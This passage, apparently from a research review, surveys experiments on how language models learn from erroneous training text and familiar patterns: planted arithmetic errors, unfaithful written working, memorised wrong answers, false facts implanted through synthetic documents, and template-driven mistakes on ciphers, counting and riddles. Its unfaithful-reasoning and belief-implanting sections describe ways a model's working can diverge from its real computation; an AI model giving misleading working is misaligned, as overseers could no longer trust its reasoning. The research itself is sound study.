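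A further control varied how easily a model could learn which wrong answer to expect. In one kind of corpus, the false answer to a multiplication was the true product plus an offset from a fixed table of ten, selected by the last digit of one number in the problem. For example, if the offset for 7 is 3, then 27 × 4 becomes 111. In other corpora, the errors were chosen at random, or by a formula that used every number in the problem and that the models never learned. Krestnikov scored these three kinds of corpus against the same set of possible errors, about 17.5 per problem on average, and also trained models on a single consistent rule. The ranges cover models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

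| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a formula the models never learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By one digit of the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
| By a single consistent rule | 49.3–50.7% |

The formula that uses all the numbers is as regular as the one that uses a single digit, but the models treated its results much like random errors. The deciding factor seems to be whether the model can predict the mistake. When two or three digits determined the offset, which is harder to learn, the share was close to 49%.

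The result for one digit does not show that the models had adopted the false system. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still more probable than the table's wrong answer, with 65.1% of their combined probability. The correct answer had about 43% of the total probability, the table's wrong answer about 24%, and other wrong answers the rest. The models may have shifted towards the false system, or they may just have become less confident in the correct answer. Krestnikov's saved results cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the random and learnable corpora did not contain the same problems.

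Many human mistakes are predictable in this sense. Pupils who write (a + b)² = a² + b² all get the same wrong answer to a given problem, whereas slips of the pen produce different ones. The experiments suggest that repeating the pupils' mistake in training text would make a particular wrong answer more likely than the same number of slips would.

### Wrong steps before a right answer

Solutions with correct final answers can also contain errors in their working. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small models on chains with one intermediate step, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. In some chains they replaced a number in the problem, or the intermediate result, with a random number. They always kept the correct final answer to the original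 problem.

To test whether a trained model used the working, Wang and colleagues changed the intermediate result and checked whether the final answer changed too. It did when the training text had few errors in the working, and even when it had none, although a model could then have predicted every final answer from the problem alone. They suggest that training favours the simpler calculation, since 18 − 19 takes one operation and 2 × 9 − 19 takes two. In support of this, models trained on more errors in the working still used it when the problem was harder to solve in one go.

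Above a certain rate of errors, the models stopped using the working. In one run, 1% of the problems and 10% of the intermediate results contained a random number. When the problem and the working implied different answers, the working was therefore at fault about eleven times as often as the problem (0.1 × 0.99 against 0.01 × 0.9). The model first learned to rely on the working and got about 90% of final answers right, then learned to calculate from the problem and reached about 99%. This made it better at predicting the training text, but its working became less informative because such a model can write a wrong intermediate result and still give the right answer.

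Between these two stages, the model spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when the problem and the working disagreed. In the run just described, this uncertainty faded as training continued and the loss fell further. When the problem and the working had equal error rates of 10%, the model was still in this stage when training ended. A deeper model passed through the stage too quickly for the rise in uncertainty to show, but the rise reappeared when the researchers made the task harder. The timing, and sometimes the final behaviour, also varied with the random seed. Uncertainty about the answer can thus be a sign of broken working at one point in training and stop being one later.

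Models can produce invalid working even if their training text contains none. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on computer-generated word problems. The generator records which quantities each step should use, so a program can check the working. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and all their solutions were valid. On new problems with 15 operations, only 0.5% of the models' correct answers came with invalid working. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). About half of these 750 passed every check of notation and arithmetic. Almost all of that half were invalid because a step used the wrong quantities, which can be detected only by comparing the working with the problem.

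Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on solutions that belonged to other problems. These models never wrote valid working, but they correctly answered 82% of new problems within the difficulty range of their training. Models trained without any working did slightly better, at 88%, so the irrelevant solutions seem to have contributed no useful calculation. The models had learned what a solution looks like but mostly got the answer some other way. On longer problems their accuracy fell to between 16% and 20%, close to the 15% they would get by always answering zero.

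### Memorised errors and hidden correct answers

A wrong answer can also get nearly all the probability. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, typically giving 5% of them a random wrong answer, such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the true sum is 7564). Each sum had only one answer in the training text, and the models saw it about 600 times. By the end they reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and also added new pairs of numbers correctly.

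The models had learned the rule before the exceptions. About a third of the way through training, they gave the true sum for nearly all the lines with wrong answers, although they had never seen the true sum for any of them. They began giving the memorised wrong answers only later.

The model had not completely lost the true sums. A technique called the logit lens shows which token a model would output if it stopped processing at a given layer. For the memorised lines, the third layer of a four-layer model indicated the correct first digit about half of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. By the final layer, it indicated the memorised digit roughly 100% of the time and the correct one roughly 0%. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the rest of the true sum almost perfectly. They also replaced the higher layers' activity, the internal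 numbers computed there, with activity from an earlier stage of training, which greatly weakened the memorised answers but barely affected new sums.

So a model may have calculated the right answer even when it gives that answer a low probability. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, likewise recovered the correct answers to three-digit additions from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. Simple detectors they trained on this activity predicted with over 90% accuracy whether an output was correct. A log-likelihood is computed only from the model's output, so it would miss this information.

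Du and colleagues' result depends on errors being rare. They tested error rates from 2% to 10% and acknowledge that generalisation eventually collapses as the rate rises. Krestnikov's corpora are a much harsher test because half of the solutions contain errors.

### Do the results carry over to large models?

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and all of them were trained on artificial text. Krestnikov's largest had 3.08 billion parameters and was trained on only part of its corpus, which consisted entirely of mathematics exercises. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Du and colleagues found that a model with half a billion parameters also computed the true sum before the memorised answer, but they trained that model from scratch too. By contrast, a model already trained on a large part of the web can add before it is trained on a researcher's planted errors.

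Experiments on such models suggest that consistency and frequency still matter. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tried to implant false facts by further training models on invented documents. Making the documents agree with each other and state the false fact more directly strengthened the model's belief in it substantially, while making them more realistic mattered much less. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) further trained existing models on sentences about fictional people, with some facts appearing more often than others. The more frequent facts gained probability in all nine runs, but the average effect was about ten times as large in Ministral as in Llama. The direction of such an effect may carry over from one model to another even when its size does not.

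In ordinary text, unlike in most of Krestnikov's corpora, true statements also tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show with a one-layer model that this pattern is enough for likelihood training to produce an internal distinction between true and false, because the distinction helps predict the next statement. A model might therefore give a consistent false rule less probability when trained on real text than on an artificial corpus, if the rule mostly appears in otherwise unreliable documents, but this would not apply to a misconception that careful writers share.

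*Shape of Thought* (2025) compares right and wrong solutions more directly, in models with ordinary pre-training. The experimenters had a model write deliberately flawed solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, with invented formulas and wrong final answers, then trained other models further on them. A moderate proportion of flawed solutions did little harm, though accuracy fell steadily as the proportion rose from 25% to 100%. Before this training had any effect, the average loss per token was between 0.55 and 0.59 on the model-written solutions, including the set in which every solution was flawed, and 0.86 on correct solutions written by people. These losses correspond to perplexities of at most about 1.8 for the model-written solutions and about 2.4 for the human-written ones, so the models gave the flawed solutions more probability per token than the correct human-written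 ones. The two sets differ in style as well as correctness, and style probably explains most of the gap.

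## How do common patterns affect arithmetic and other exact tasks?

Many tasks have exactly one right output. The product of 23 and 18 is 414 no matter how rarely people write that number, and a coded message has one correct decoding even if the result is a strange sentence. A system that followed the right procedure would do equally well whether the answer was common or rare. Researchers can therefore test whether familiar patterns affect models trained on ordinary text by comparing tasks that are equally hard but not equally common.

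### Common and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" The first number in each question was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. GPT-J's training text is public, so they could count how often each number occurs in it. They then compared the model's accuracy on the most common tenth of first numbers with its accuracy on the least common tenth.

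After two solved examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems right, with an accuracy gap of 77.6 percentage points between common and rare numbers. Even between 24 and 23, accuracy differed by more than 20 points. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right and the gap between common and rare numbers was 16.8 points. Even the least common of these numbers occur millions of times in the training text.

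Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply and could also explain the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers. The gap disappeared when the task was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. After eight solved examples, GPT-J did this almost perfectly for common and rare numbers alike, so a model can evidently learn to apply a simple enough rule to any number.

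### Common and rare answers

McCoy and colleagues designed their tests to separate commonness from difficulty. Bayes' rule, like Tiwari and colleagues' split, makes an answer's probability depend on how well it fits the input and how common it is as text. For a cipher, only the correct decoding fits the coded message, so it should not matter how common that sentence is. But if a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, several sentences will remain plausible, and the model will tend to favour the most common one. McCoy and colleagues use the rule to describe the problem and do not claim that models calculate its parts separately.

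Their main cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second set by swapping in unlikely words of the same length, and a third by shuffling the words of the second, producing sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. The coded versions were about equally improbable in all three sets, so the difference in accuracy came from how probable the decoded sentences were.

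GPT-4 also did better on more common versions of the task. With the ordinary sentences, it decoded 82% of messages that used a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A shift of two cannot be harder than both of the others, but it is less common in web text. The most common shifts there are 1, 3 and 13, partly because Julius Caesar used a shift of three and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

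GPT-4 also did better with a common formula than with a rare one. It correctly multiplied by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, 33% of the time, but it was never right when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. The gap remained when McCoy and colleagues chose inputs that gave both formulas the same right answers, so it came from the formula and not from the resulting numbers. In one example, GPT-4 answered 457.6 when asked to apply the rare formula to 328, but the right answer was 490.2. The Fahrenheit conversion would have given 622.4, so in this case the model had not simply substituted the familiar formula.

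GPT-4 also counted a row of 30 letters correctly, but answered 30 again when there were 29. McCoy and colleagues ran a larger test on lists of up to 100 items. Because large numbers are both rarer and harder to count to, the researchers compared numbers that are much more common than their neighbours, such as round ones, with those neighbours. Accuracy was higher on the common numbers. A model that answers 30 for any list of about that length will be right when there are 30 items and wrong when there are 29, so higher accuracy on 30 need not mean that the model counts better at that length.

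How common the input was had a weaker effect. When GPT-4 encoded English sentences in the 13-letter cipher, it got 21% of ordinary sentences right and 11% of shuffled ones, but in three other tasks the effect was not statistically significant. All of these tests asked for an answer with little or no written working. McCoy and colleagues accept that better prompting can raise accuracy considerably, and claim only that rare cases are harder for a model than common ones.

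### Reasoning models and models from 2026

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tests. It decoded 92% of the cipher messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

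The effect of task rarity shrank much more. GPT-4 formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of a list of words but only 3% from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. However, o1 used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. A gap in accuracy also reappeared when sorting was made harder. When every word began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

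In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) report a related test on 205 models, including leading ones from 2026. They asked each model to count a row of identical symbols without using tools. Every model whose limit they could determine counted reliably up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, for example, was right at every length up to 317 apart from a few isolated errors, so whether the answer was a common number can hardly have mattered within that range.

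Beyond the limit, many wrong answers were round numbers that did not follow the true count. This resembles GPT-4 answering 30 when the correct answer was 29, although roundness is only a rough stand-in for frequency in training text. But in Gemini 3.7 Flash, 32 of 47 errors beyond the limit were exactly 100 too low. A preference for common numbers would not explain these errors, because the last two digits were correct.

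Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They suggest that written notes help little with identical symbols because a note cannot be matched to a particular place in the row.

The newer results fit the explanation from Bayes' rule fairly well. How common an output is has little effect when a model can do the task reliably, because the model has little uncertainty about the answer. Models are more likely to produce familiar outputs on tasks they can't do reliably, but this explains only some of their errors.

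### How probable are the wrong answers?

Most of these results concern accuracy, which does not show whether the remaining probability goes mostly to one familiar wrong answer or is spread across many.

If a model always writes the most probable next token, as in McCoy and colleagues' tests, the first wrong token in an answer must have had a higher probability than the right one. But the complete wrong answer can still be less probable than the right answer. Suppose each answer has two tokens, and the first has a probability of 0.5 in the wrong answer and 0.4 in the right one. If the second has a probability of 0.5 in the wrong answer and 1 in the right one, the complete answers have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.4.

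One of the cipher tests gives better evidence about which wrong answers are likely. McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with an unlikely word of similar spelling, so that one sentence included "a bridge of their owl". GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 wrote the familiar word more often than the correct one. When GPT-4 attempted a shift of ten letters, which it could hardly do, some of its answers were famous quotations almost unrelated to the coded message, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

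In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, to count the words in eleven-word lists. They supplied the first digit of the answer, 1, and measured the probabilities for the next digit. The model gave 2 a probability of 0.885 and the correct digit, 1, a probability of 0.111, which makes 12 about eight times as likely as 11. The two answers differ only in the number, so familiar wording does not explain the preference for 12, and holding the template constant would not remove it.

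It is less clear that 12 is a frequent answer because it is a common number. On the same lists, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B often turned odd counts into nearby even ones, Llama 70B mostly counted too low, and OLMo 32B's wrong answers clustered on a few middling numbers, most often 11, 8 and 9. If number frequency caused these errors, they would presumably be more alike, since the models were trained on broadly similar web text. Ait Hou and colleagues also checked number frequencies in a sample of 50,000 documents from OLMo's training data, and these did not explain its most common wrong answers. When a model answered wrongly, the correct count was usually still present inside it, as with the memorised sums that Du and colleagues studied. A simple detector could read the count from the model's internal activity in 85% to 96% of these cases.

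The evidence of a frequency effect is stronger for single digits. Under Benford's law, which holds for many collections of numbers, the first digit is *d* with a probability of log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that digits in a large training corpus closely follow this pattern. They then tested models on arithmetic problems in which all ten digits are equally common in the right answers. Small open models wrote too many low digits, especially 1. In Mistral 7B, which they examined most closely, the first wrong digit in an answer was skewed towards low digits even more strongly than the model's output as a whole.

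To test whether this bias causes errors, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of units in each model that most favoured the digit 1. This corrected 0.2% to 5% of answers, depending on the model and task. But it also made other answers wrong, and overall accuracy never rose or fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. The bias probably has more effect on which wrong digit a model writes than on how often it makes mistakes.

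### Tracing a wrong token to its source

Comparisons over many answers cannot show whether a familiar phrase caused a particular error. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, try to determine this for OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model with a searchable training corpus.

They begin by locating the error. A model trained to grade reasoning scores every step of a failed solution, and they keep the first step that scores below a threshold. GPT-4o then marks the wrong tokens in that step. For each wrong token, they list the 20 tokens that OLMo considered most probable at that point and look up how often each one occurs in the training corpus in a similar context. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

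score = ρ({P(*x*₁), …, P(*x*₂₀)}, {*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*₂₀)})

Here P(*xᵢ*) is the model's probability for a candidate and *f*(*xᵢ*) is its count in the corpus. The score is 1 if the probabilities and counts rank the candidates in the same order, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. With four candidates, the score is 0.8 if the rankings differ only in the order of the first two.

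Li and colleagues calculate this score three times, with a different count each time:

- **Local:** how often the candidate directly follows the words just before it. They use the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus together with the token the model wrote.
- **Mid-range:** how often the candidate occurs together with influential words from the solution so far. To find these, they take the shortest opening part of the solution that is enough to make the model produce the token, and pick the five tokens in it that affect the prediction most.
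- **Long-range:** how often the candidate occurs together with the five most influential tokens in the question.

The highest of the three scores determines the source of an error. In one solution, OLMo was counting the fruits in a list and wrongly wrote that one was "appearing 5 times". The 5 had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. The method therefore attributes the error to the local context, where "appearing 5" is a frequent phrase.

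Li and colleagues applied the method to four tasks. Each task had a common version and rarer versions, such as ones with larger numbers, binary numbers or longer lists. The table shows the share of wrong tokens attributed to each source.

| Task | Version | Local | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | Common | 67.3% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Word problems | Rare | 47.4% | 29.9% | 22.7% |
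| Calculating formulas | Common | 51.7% | 18.6% | 29.7% |
| Calculating formulas | Rare | 44.3% | 25.3% | 30.4% |
| Counting | Common | 52.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Counting | Rare | 66.3% | 20.7% | 13.0% |
| Capitalising titles | Common | 64.7% | 14.1% | 21.2% |
| Capitalising titles | Rare | 64.9% | 18.5% | 16.6% |

The claim in the paper's abstract that local memorisation leads to up to 67% of wrong tokens is too strong. The method assigns every wrong token to the source with the highest of three scores, even if all three are low, so the shares always add up to 100%. It has no category for errors with another cause, such as a failed calculation. The table does suggest that when training frequencies match the model's probabilities, the words immediately before the error usually match best.

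Correct steps had higher scores than wrong ones on the common versions of the tasks but lower scores on the rare versions, so a high score alone does not show that a step is wrong. Within a step already known to be wrong, however, the scores help to find the mistake. The token with the highest score was one of the wrong tokens 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a token picked at random.

### Copying the number in the expected place

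A pattern can also involve where a number appears. Written solutions usually state the result at the end of the working and then repeat it as the final answer, so a model can predict the final answer by copying the last number. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested how much three small models rely on this copying. Liu took school-level word problems that each model had solved correctly, altered the numbers in its working, and had the model write only the final answer. The table shows how often that answer was right. The number of problems varies slightly between rows.

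| Working given to the model | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| All numbers wrong except the answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Correct steps, wrong number in place of the answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |

Wrong intermediate steps made almost no difference if the right answer was still there, but replacing that answer with a wrong number made even correct steps almost useless. With correct steps and no number to copy, Qwen finished the calculation in 39.9% of cases, compared with 10.6% without any working. The wrong number therefore kept Qwen from using a calculation it could sometimes complete. Gemma's results are harder to interpret because it often failed even with its own unchanged working.

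The wording around the number mattered as well as its position. When Liu added a wrong number after the correct result in a phrase such as "the answer is", Qwen and Llama copied it almost 90% of the time. When the wrong number appeared alone, Qwen copied it 45% of the time and Llama 26%. When "Note:" introduced it, the rates were 21% for Qwen and 34% for Llama. The models seem to have learned a template with a slot for the answer, and they mostly copied whatever number was in it.

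In these experiments, the models always wrote the most probable next token. So when they copied a wrong number, its token was more probable than the correct number's at the first point where the two differed, even though the correct result was still in the working. But Liu had inserted the wrong number into that working. In unaltered solutions, the final answer matched the last number in the working for 90.5% to 95.7% of wrong answers, depending on the model. Liu takes this as further evidence of the shortcut, but a model that miscalculated the last step and then reported that result would produce the same match.

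Larger models copied the added wrong number less often. Qwen 7B did so only 9.5% of the time, and Llama 8B between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on the kind of wrong number. Both still depended heavily on seeing the right answer. When all the other numbers were wrong, including the right answer raised accuracy by 94 points in Qwen 7B and 80 points in Llama 8B. Correct intermediate numbers added another 20 points in Llama 8B, compared with less than one point in the 1B model. So the larger models still take the answer from the end of the working, but they are less likely to copy a number that does not fit. Liu tested only two models of this size and treats the difference as preliminary.

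## Do models answer the question asked or the one it resembles?

In Liu's tests, models copied whatever number stood in the slot for the answer. A whole question can also follow a familiar pattern but ask for something different, like a well-known riddle with its trick removed. A model that has learned the pattern may then answer the original question instead. Researchers study this by changing familiar sentences, school problems and puzzles so that the usual answer is wrong.

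### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Questions on one subject often share a sentence structure, so the structure alone carries some information about the answer. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call a syntactic template (a frequent sequence of parts of speech) spuriously predictive in a subject area if it is significantly more frequent there than in the data as a whole:

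P(template | subject) > P(template)

Bayes' rule shows what a model can gain from this:

P(subject | template) = P(subject) × P(template | subject) / P(template)

Suppose 5% of all questions are about geography, and one template accounts for 20% of geography questions but only 2% of questions overall. A question with this template has a 50% chance of being about geography. Using this clue helps a model predict its training text, but it can mislead the model when a question about food uses the same template.

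To test for this, Shaib and colleagues write five kinds of prompt. In their main example, the subject is Paris and the expected answer is France:

| Kind | Example | Structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Kept | Kept |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Kept | Kept |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Kept | Broken |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Kept | Broken |
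| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Changed | Kept |

A model that went by meaning would answer "France" only to the exact, synonym and paraphrase prompts. A model that had merely memorised that Paris goes with France would give that answer to all five, even if they used a template from another subject. Shaib and colleagues therefore conclude that a model relies on structure only if it scores well on prompts that keep the meaning and use the subject's own template, and its scores drop sharply when the template comes from another subject. They average the probability of the expected answer separately over prompts that keep the meaning and prompts that break it, then measure the drop in the sum of the two averages.

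They then further trained OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own template. The table shows how often the instruction-trained versions gave the expected answer.

| Model size | Template | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Own subject | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
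| 1 billion | Other subject | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7 billion | Own subject | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7 billion | Other subject | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13 billion | Own subject | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13 billion | Other subject | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

With the subject's own template, the models did equally well on synonyms and antonyms. If they had used the meaning of the words connecting the two names, replacing those words with opposites should have changed many answers. The equal scores suggest that these words contributed almost nothing beyond their place in the sentence. But random words with the right parts of speech, as in "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", lowered the score to between 0.13 and 0.24, so structure alone was usually not enough. Antonyms may have worked much better because they tend to appear in the same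 contexts as the words they replace.

The training data also encouraged the models to rely on structure. Every sentence stated only that two things were associated, because a phrase such as "is located in" would have revealed the subject. The template was therefore the main clue to the kind of fact required, and a model that learned to use it fit the data well. The experiment shows that models can learn to answer by structure when structure is informative, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

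Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not trained. When asked to judge the sentiment of short messages, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on synonym prompts with templates from the right subject and 0.36 on those with other templates. However, they counted a template as belonging to the right subject if the model had already answered its exact version correctly. Rewordings of prompts that a model gets right are bound to be easier than rewordings of those it gets wrong, so some drop would appear even in a model that did not rely on structure. They call their GPT-4o results speculative because they could not check the model's training data. They did not test reasoning models.

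### School problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, into templates with slots for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and gave them to 25 models. In a further test, they added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The right total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the small ones and answered 185.

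| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. The small drops in the second column are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the study on 20 of the open models and allowed for some questions being harder than others. The change was statistically significant in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after allowing for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. For two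 models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than learned patterns. An effect can be real without reaching significance in a test based on 100 questions, but the drop was clearly not as general as the original study suggested.

The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect, but Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine it. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models learned from problems in which all the information was needed. On this view, the learned template uses every number in the question. Most of the models they tried did not regain their accuracy even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause.

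Distracting context affects later models less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies several kinds of change to the same 100 questions. Only GPT-4o-mini's results collapsed when the questions included distracting context, and the stronger models handled most changes of format and wording.

### Puzzles without the difficulty

Changing a puzzle so that its well-known solution no longer applies is a harder test than changing its numbers, which leaves the method of solution intact. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 riddles from the internet, changing a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of the horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, the day after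 he arrived. In another original, six people each take one of six eggs from a basket, yet one egg is still in it, because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version only five people take an egg, so one is left over.

Nine models answered every riddle ten times, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. A hundred adults each answered six riddles, three of each kind. Any answer that logically resolved the riddle counted as correct, even if it was not the intended one.

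| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Average of the models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

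Of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from searching for a trick that was no longer there. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the error rates also estimate how much probability the models assigned to wrong answers. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 assigned an estimated two thirds or so of its probability to wrong answers.

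To test whether the models remembered the originals, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each riddle and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Each standard deviation of extra recall multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 on originals and by 0.76 on altered riddles. But remembering a riddle does not make the error inevitable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 86.0% of the altered versions.

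According to Fascendini and colleagues, none of the nine models used extended reasoning. They switched it off explicitly only for Qwen, whose long responses kept timing out, and ran the other models on their default settings. The results therefore mainly concern quick answers and cannot show whether the same models would do better with time to reason.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier group of models with extended reasoning in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They took 97 well-known puzzles and made the answers obvious with small edits. One puzzle has an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some mathematics. The simplified version has 15 purple chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow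 one and all of them end up maroon.

OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that all the chameleons could become maroon, but its argument came from the original puzzle. It calculated a quantity that meetings between chameleons cannot change and showed that this quantity did not rule out an all-maroon island, without showing how the meetings could produce one.

For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also moved the simplified version to a new setting but kept its logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models; all except GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are reasoning models.

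| Model | Original puzzle | Simplified puzzle | Simplified, in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this test did better on the simplified puzzles in the new setting than in the old one, by 5 to 19 percentage points. With 64 puzzles, 5 points is only about three answers, so the improvement across all nine models is better evidence than any single gap. The comparison suggests that models could often solve the simple problem but failed because it looked like the hard one.

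### Familiar stories and familiar logic

A template can also lie in the logic of a puzzle instead of its wording. In the muddy children puzzle, each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy and then repeatedly asks who knows whether they are muddy themselves. If two are muddy, each of them sees one muddy child. That child would have known at once if nobody else had been muddy, so when neither knows in the first round, both know in the second. In general, if the father announces at least *q* muddy children and there are really *k*, then

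round in which the muddy children know = *k* − *q* + 1

and the clean children know one round later. Someone who recognises the puzzle can use this rule without following the children's reasoning.

For *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) wrote 1,400 puzzles of this type. Some used one of three classic stories, including the muddy children, and the rest used one of four new stories, such as gymnasts finding out who has reached an Olympic final. In half of the puzzles, everyone could see everyone else, so the rule applied. In the other half, each character could see only a random selection of the others, so the rule no longer works and a solver has to track which possibilities each answer rules out.

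The scores below are macro-F1 scores, which average a model's performance on puzzles whose answer is yes and puzzles whose answer is no. A perfect score is 1. A model that always answered yes would score 0.375 on the puzzles with limited views.

| Model | Classic story, full view | New story, full view | Classic story, limited view | New story, limited view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.582 | 0.611 |
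| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.595 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.338 | 0.562 |
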